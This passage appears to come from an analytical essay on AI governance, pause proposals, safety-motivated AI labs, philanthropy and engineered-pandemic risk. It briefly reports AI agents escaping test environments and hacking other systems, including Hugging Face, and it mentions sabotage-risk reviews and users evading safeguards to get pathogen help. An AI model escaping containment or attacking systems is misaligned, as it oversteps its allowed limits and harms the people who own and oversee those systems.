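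The law also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems in use better than the underlying models. The Commission says it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as serious incidents, but neither its guidelines nor the voluntary code for developers is binding. The law may soon face its first big test. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. It is too early to say whether the Commission's powers have made any model safer.

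Members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
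- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act has the most direct mechanism for reducing risk, because it covers models that a company uses internally. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

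All these measures could backfire. Reporting rules and audits probably carry the least risk, because they mainly add paperwork and a company can easily comply without moving abroad. A power to block models could prevent a disaster, but a regulator could also use it to favour a politically connected company. Muehlhauser's difficulty applies to all these policies, but much more to some than to others.

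### What a six-week delay achieves

Slowing AI down is the hardest case. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

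The AI Futures Project, which made the 2027 forecast above, modelled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about ten hours for each week of delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

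This estimate measures only how much later capabilities arrive because of the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its weights, the delay could be very valuable even if capabilities arrived on the same day. But outsiders can't easily verify the delay, so rivals are unlikely to match it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin.

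Amodei also proposed a rule that seems to do more. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
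| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delays can exceed the waiting period because the wait applies to one model after another. They are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence that long. The two analyses aren't independent because they rely on the same model of AI progress, and Lifland calls that model's results highly uncertain.

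### The case for a wider pause

Anyone who thinks safety will take years to work out needs much more than a waiting period. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's full plan would delay superintelligence to 2040.

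Some supporters of a pause argue that nobody knows how to write a safety standard that would reliably prevent a catastrophe, so they would trust only a rule against building the dangerous system. Some of them concede that a global pause is unlikely but think every other plan is worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are enormous, and he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz responds that only the first is about other countries, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. His answer matters because a good enough treaty would resolve his objection if it is mostly about China, but no treaty would address the other two reasons.

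The lost benefits deserve more attention than supporters of a pause usually give them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. The figure of a tenth is invented, but most people who expect a substantial risk from AI would think a successful one-year pause could easily achieve this reduction. It is harder to judge whether a pause would succeed, and a failed one might increase the risk by more than 0.075 points.

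Opponents describe two ways this could happen. First, chips and ideas could accumulate during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. Also limiting research and the supply of chips, rather than only large training runs, would reduce this problem but be harder to enforce. Second, enforcement could give governments dangerous new powers. Supporters reply that controls on nuclear material have not produced global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a fair point about today's AI, but it will weaken if developers learn to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

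### Who gains if only some stop

If one company stops, it loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the lead may pass to a company that is less careful about safety. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, take the letter seriously in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They recommend preparing now for a slowdown, through steps that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated.

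If all the American companies stop, China gains. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so on his figures an American pause of more than a year could give up the lead. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, so he considers Chinese cooperation probably essential. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger, especially when measured by how far Chinese companies would push beyond the point where the Americans had stopped. He may well be right, since it is easier to copy a leading model than to overtake it. A pause of a few months therefore puts the lead at much less risk than one of several years, but it also achieves much less.

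If every country paused AI development, none would gain an advantage, but the agreement would have to hold. *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (Hear This Idea, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined agreement among prehistoric people not to farm for 5,000 years. Somebody would eventually have planted something, and farming states would have expanded at everyone else's expense. An AI pause would be easier to keep in one respect, because it would only need to last until people had learned to build AI safely. But they could disagree about whether that had happened, and the country that most wanted to resume would have a reason to say it had.

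Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The 1946 talks on atomic energy failed over a similar problem, since neither side would give up its advantage first. But the White House has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that later agreements could build on.

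A few more people could probably do the most good in AI governance by working on verification. A government that can't detect a secret training run has little reason to agree to a pause, however much it fears AI. Better verification methods would also help enforce waiting periods and other weaker rules, so the work would be useful even if no country agreed to pause.

### Is policy work more neglected than technical research?

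Some donors think AI governance work, and advocacy in particular, is the best priority. They argue that the field has plenty of papers about good policies but too few people presenting those policies to politicians. One estimate is that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate.

McAleese's headcounts give this some support. If a quarter of the roughly 500 people he counted outside technical research in 2025 were advocates, there would be 125 advocates and 600 technical researchers. With logarithmic returns and everything else equal, one more advocate would do nearly five times as much good as one more technical researcher. But the non-technical group had grown fivefold since 2022, much faster than the technical one, so this advantage may be shrinking quickly.

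Policy work also faces opponents who try to undo it, which technical research usually doesn't. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics, and many people who aren't counted as AI safety staff now push against them. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and how Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson ended up on the same side. One more person calling for AI regulation adds little to a movement of that size.

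The strongest objection to more advocacy, which goes back to Muehlhauser, is that advocates could get bad policies passed faster if nobody knows which ones help. That was a good reason to favour research in 2020. It is less persuasive now because experts have spent years scrutinising many of the measures before legislatures, such as incident reporting and independent testing, and these are unlikely to do much harm. The most neglected work seems to be between research and campaigning, such as drafting a bill that companies can't satisfy just by filing more paperwork, or training auditors before 2028. Few people can do this work well, and donors can't quickly increase their number.

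### What the 2026 elections changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could matter even if no bill passes, because they can force companies to produce documents that no current law requires them to publish.

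Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI decided few votes in the Democrats' victory, outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, which should make politicians less afraid of regulating AI. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely.

A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Supporters will therefore need Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far. A modest law on testing and reporting looks achievable in 2027, but one that seriously slows AI down would probably need either the president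 to change his mind or a much more frightening incident than any so far.

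## AI companies founded to make AI safer: what concern about AI has led to

Some people who believed that AI mattered more than anything else decided to build it themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and each company has since trained some of the most capable AI systems in the world. These founders had more money, talent and access than almost anyone else who acted on that fear, so whether they reduced the danger is important evidence about what acting on it can lead to.

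### The reasons they gave

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That summer Hassabis and Legg spoke at a conference run by the organisation now called MIRI. They got to know Peter Thiel there, and he became their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested after Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him to worry about AI. In a 2011 interview Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it.

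Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind too, and he distrusted Google's control of it. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed him a proposal, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His reasoning was close to that behind Szilard's letter to Roosevelt. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would not need to earn a return for investors.

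Other emails from the lawsuit show that the founders soon distrusted one another. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the control he wanted could make him the dictator. That year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board hoping to influence how the company handled safety.

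Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3. He and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first round of investment. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it had kept the first version of its model, Claude, from the public in 2022. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes the company's legal purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

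Fear of a single dominant AI developer has helped create at least four more developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who didn't trust the leading developer at the time. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 for similar reasons.

### How the companies may have helped

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safety measures to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months, and 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would do the same. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, the California law that made publishing a safety framework compulsory. Such a law is easier to pass when a leading company already does what it requires. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the spread of these policies, however,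 since METR had helped develop the idea and other companies might have adopted it anyway.

Outside researchers have also gained access they couldn't have demanded. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and METR assessed the report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning.

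This access has led to both criticism and praise. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself. A company that cared only about its image would probably have published less.

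The founders' influence on politics is more mixed, because they and their companies have funded both sides of the debate over AI law. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman, who is still at OpenAI, helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes much state regulation of AI.

### How they may have made things worse

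Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had not released it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried out its own product within months. Anthropic entered the market in 2023 and has since grown faster than either. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, which raised the growth rate of the whole industry. More revenue lets companies buy more computing power and build better models. But Anthropic's growth slowed to less than fivefold a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it is too early to conclude that the company has permanently accelerated the industry.

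Competition has also weakened some of the founders' promises. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how the company replaced that commitment in February 2026 with published goals on which it grades itself. The company's market value had meanwhile risen from about $4 billion to $380 billion, although Tech Trenches doesn't claim this caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

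Kaplan has a point, because a company that stops alone loses its influence and may not slow anyone else. But every developer can make the same argument, and each new competitor makes it more persuasive. If fierce competition justifies dropping a safety promise, the promise will offer little protection when people most need it.

In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concludes that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic later decided to delay training by six weeks, which was a small exception.

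### What METR found

The best evidence about speed comes from inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's main measure was an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave little weight to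 informal polls in which employees felt 12 times as productive, because people answered them quickly and one person's productivity is not the whole company's.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report that August, putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

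Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

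Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Not wanting to speed up other developers is a good safety reason for secrecy, much like Szilard's. But secrecy also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

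### What would have happened without them

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. The same people might have built similar models at OpenAI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

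Rivals' internal plans could help narrow the question by showing when they had intended to build or release similar systems, and whether a competitor made them hurry. Anthropic's delay is also a small test, because if rivals don't slow down at all, pressure from Anthropic probably doesn't set their pace. The strongest evidence of benefits would be a company that adopted one of Anthropic's safety practices before any law required it, and kept the practice when it cost money.

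Without DeepMind, the timing of AI progress might have changed only modestly, because Google started another deep learning group in 2011 and academic researchers had a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. The case that harm outweighed benefit is strongest for OpenAI. It committed to large language models earlier and more heavily than its rivals, and ChatGPT made Google hurry. But Google's researchers published the design behind these models in 2017, and somebody would probably have scaled it up before long. Anthropic's effect is the hardest of the three to judge. It was founded after GPT-3 came out and held its first model back, so it didn't start the race, but it became one of the strongest competitors in it.

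Suppose that a company brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and that each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The lost time then adds half a percentage point of risk, and founding the company was worthwhile only if its safety work and influence remove more than that. If it brought AI forward by only one month, they would need to remove more than about 0.17 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much such a company speeds up AI or reduces risk well enough to replace them.

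Muehlhauser described the same uncertainty in policy work, about whether an action will help or harm, but here trillions of dollars are involved. The founders were right that AI would be important, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether building it would help. Someone considering a job at one of these companies today faces a narrower question, because refusing it won't undo the founding. They need to judge what they would add in that job, and whether they would mainly make the company safer or faster.

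### How much of the money may reach AI safety

Building AI has also produced a fortune that could dwarf all earlier funding for AI safety. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each stake at about 240 million shares. The pledge is therefore worth

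7 × 240 million × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

Every $10 change in the share price adds or removes about $13 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated that the same pledge was worth less than $80 billion at the last private price before the offering.

But Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as revocable statements of intent with no legal force. She adds that Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matches shares that employees promise to charity, in some cases three for one. At the offering price, these two channels would come to roughly $136 billion, bringing the total with the founders' pledges to about $250 billion.

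Very little of this money will arrive soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable. If AI can replace a leading company's researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, much of the money could arrive after the period when safety work mattered most.

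Rich donors also tend to give slowly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could generate at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cautioned that wealthy people in earlier philanthropic waves gave away only about 1 to 1.5% a year, compared with roughly 10% in Ransohoff's estimate. At those rates, donors with $250 billion would give between $2.5 billion and $25 billion a year.

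Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. If it were a tenth, the field would receive $250 million to $2.5 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. A tenth may be too high, given that the company's own early commitments include $200 million to study AI's effect on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

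But several people at Anthropic have close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky, the former OpenAI board member, now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, another founder, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. That money could go to AI safety, but it could equally go to malaria nets or animal welfare.

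### What a tenfold rise does to the next dollar

Suppose AI safety funding rises from $150 million to $1.5 billion a year, and each doubling solves 10% of the problem, as in the earlier example of logarithmic returns.

| Yearly funding | Share of the problem solved by the next $1 million |
|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.096% |
| $300 million | 0.048% |
| $1.5 billion | 0.0096% |

After a tenfold increase in funding, the next dollar would do a tenth as much good as before. The new money as a whole would still be very valuable. The increase is 3.3 doublings, so it would solve about a third of the problem. The average new dollar would do about a quarter as much good as the first.

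This is a reason for small donors to give early. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, considers a gift of $100,000 that would raise funding by 9% in one year but only 1% in the next, and decides that he should probably give more now. A donor who had ranked AI safety just ahead of another cause should expect a tenfold rise in AI safety funding to reverse the order, unless funding for the other cause is about to rise by a similar amount.

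The value of the next dollar could fall less than tenfold if the opportunities improve. Coefficient found in early 2025 that more capable models had made practical safety experiments more productive. If another such improvement made each doubling solve twice as much, the next dollar would be worth a fifth of its old value instead of a tenth. Safety researchers could also spend a lot on computing power and on AI agents to run their experiments.

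### Whether people are now the limit

Coefficient identified funding and talent as the two main limits on technical safety work in 2025. Late that year, its technical team had three grant investigators, each responsible for about $50 million in grants. Granting $1.5 billion at that rate would take 30 investigators. The projects would also need leaders. If each project needs $1 million and a competent leader, and there is money for 100 projects but only 30 leaders, another leader would allow one more project to start, but another million dollars would not.

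AI safety has no shortage of people who want to help. MATS, which trains people for careers in the field, runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. More money could pay for more places, but experienced researchers would still have to supervise the extra trainees. Coefficient reports that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. Coefficient also competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year.

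So technical research is probably limited more by people than by money, especially people who can lead a team or judge other people's proposals. That favours changing careers over donating, at least for someone with those skills. The argument is weaker for work that the new donors might avoid. According to Transformer, which Coefficient funds, groups calling for a pause are unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic money, while groups whose work makes the company look responsible could receive a lot.

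Independent evaluators would lose credibility if they took money from AI companies. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It could carry out its November assessment because its donors had no such stake in the result. Donors with no shares in an AI company can still do a lot of good by funding the next assessment.

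## Engineered pandemics: the closest rival to AI as a priority

If AI safety is about to receive billions of dollars, a donor who wants to prevent a global catastrophe may do more good by funding the next best cause. Many effective altruists think that is work on engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a disease that someone has made more dangerous. The disease could be released in an attack or escape in a laboratory accident.

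### How likely each catastrophe is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These are personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers and said the picture was mixed for both risks. Covid had shown how weak public health institutions were, but several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two years.

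The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI, also covered pathogens. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers kept questions about extinction and mass death from pathogens out of the main contest because written arguments might have suggested ways to cause such harm. Participants instead gave numerical estimates, without arguments, in surveys before and after the contest. Seventy-three superforecasters but only seven biosecurity experts answered the second survey.

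The newest figures for AI are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey had separate questions about slow and rapid AI progress.

| Source | Outcome | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 3.3% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
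| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Not asked | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

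The estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of more than 300, but the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk matters more for choosing between the two causes, and people disagree much less about that. Ord and the experts both put the extinction-level risk from AI at about three times that from pandemics. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the ratio is about three for the superforecasters and four for the experts. Only the superforecasters' ratio for extinction is much higher, at 38. They evidently think a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people but would almost never kill everyone. That is reasonable, since some people live in remote places and others would isolate themselves, though mirror life might be an exception.

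The levels are so far apart for several reasons. Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, while the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Many forecasters start from how often something has happened before, and no bioweapon is known to have killed 100,000 people. Someone who expects biotechnology to give many more people dangerous abilities will put less weight on that record. The organisers also recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than biologists in general.

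Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters expected about 0.2 such attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route to extinction that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may never have connected their overall estimate with the particular ways extinction could happen.

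*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with incentives for both sides to share their best points, also did little to narrow the wider disagreement. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that Ord gives too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar complaint about AI risk estimates, that no validated method supports them. A threefold difference between the two risks is therefore well within the margin of error, and we can't use it to decide which to work on.

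### What AI adds to the biological danger

Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as more people become able to, the chance that one of them will try goes up. Ord worried that language models would speed this up by teaching skills that used to take years to learn.

In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts didn't expect these abilities before 2030, but according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, models already had some of them.

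That would be alarming if good test scores meant that an amateur could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. All 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models of the day, with the models' safety filters off. They had 39 four-hour sessions to learn a series of tasks similar to those in producing a virus, with no human guidance.

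Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, the easiest of the three (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

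This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about how much models help a trained biologist who gets stuck on one step. The effect was much larger on computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference probably comes from manual skill and from mistakes that only show up in the lab.

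The trial's result surprised forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, and the median guess was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists guessed 40%. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

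A repeat might not find the same result, because the models have improved a great deal. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) reports that AI now beats experts on tests of practical laboratory problem-solving. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to give serious help with known biological or chemical weapons. In November, it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Both are a company's judgements about its own products. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a more concrete warning: five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous.

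Scientists at Imperial College London still think an AI-made virus is "highly unlikely" to cause human extinction (Pickover, *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*). They say that using AI to make such a virus takes considerable technical skill, though the barriers will fall. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, cites an experiment in which scientists built 285 AI-designed viruses meant to infect bacteria, and only 16 worked. The AI had learned from more than 14,000 related genomes, but far less data exists on the traits that would matter in a human pandemic.

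AI also helps defenders. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has started a programme to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and quotes a former health official who thinks the United States has a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. But Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI speeds up attackers more than defenders, because defence depends on physical equipment. This seems right for masks and ventilation, but is less clear for vaccines, where AI might save months.

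All this makes it harder to treat AI and pandemics as separate causes. In October 2026 a Lancet commission listed 17 major threats to health, and Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* reports that the commission judged only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI capable of causing extinction. The commission counted AI-assisted bioweapons under AI. A project to prevent attacks with these weapons could therefore count as AI safety or as biosecurity, and anyone who adds up the two risks may count the risk of such attacks twice.

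### Four ways to reduce the risk

Many of the defences against an engineered pandemic work regardless of who made the pathogen or whether they used AI.

*Screening of DNA orders* makes dangerous material harder to buy. Companies that make DNA can check each order against a database of sequences of concern and verify that the customer has a legitimate use. In the 2025 forecasting study, experts who had raised their estimate of the annual risk to 1.5% lowered it back to about 0.3% if governments made screening compulsory and AI developers added safeguards. That estimate is only an opinion about a policy nobody had tried, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two measures. But the reasoning is sound, because advice from an AI is no use to an attacker who can't get the materials.

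In the United States, an April 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to replace it, but they missed the deadline. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a bill in Congress as the first serious bipartisan attempt to make screening a legal requirement. A rule that applied to every seller would close a gap, since conditions on federal grants don't bind private buyers.

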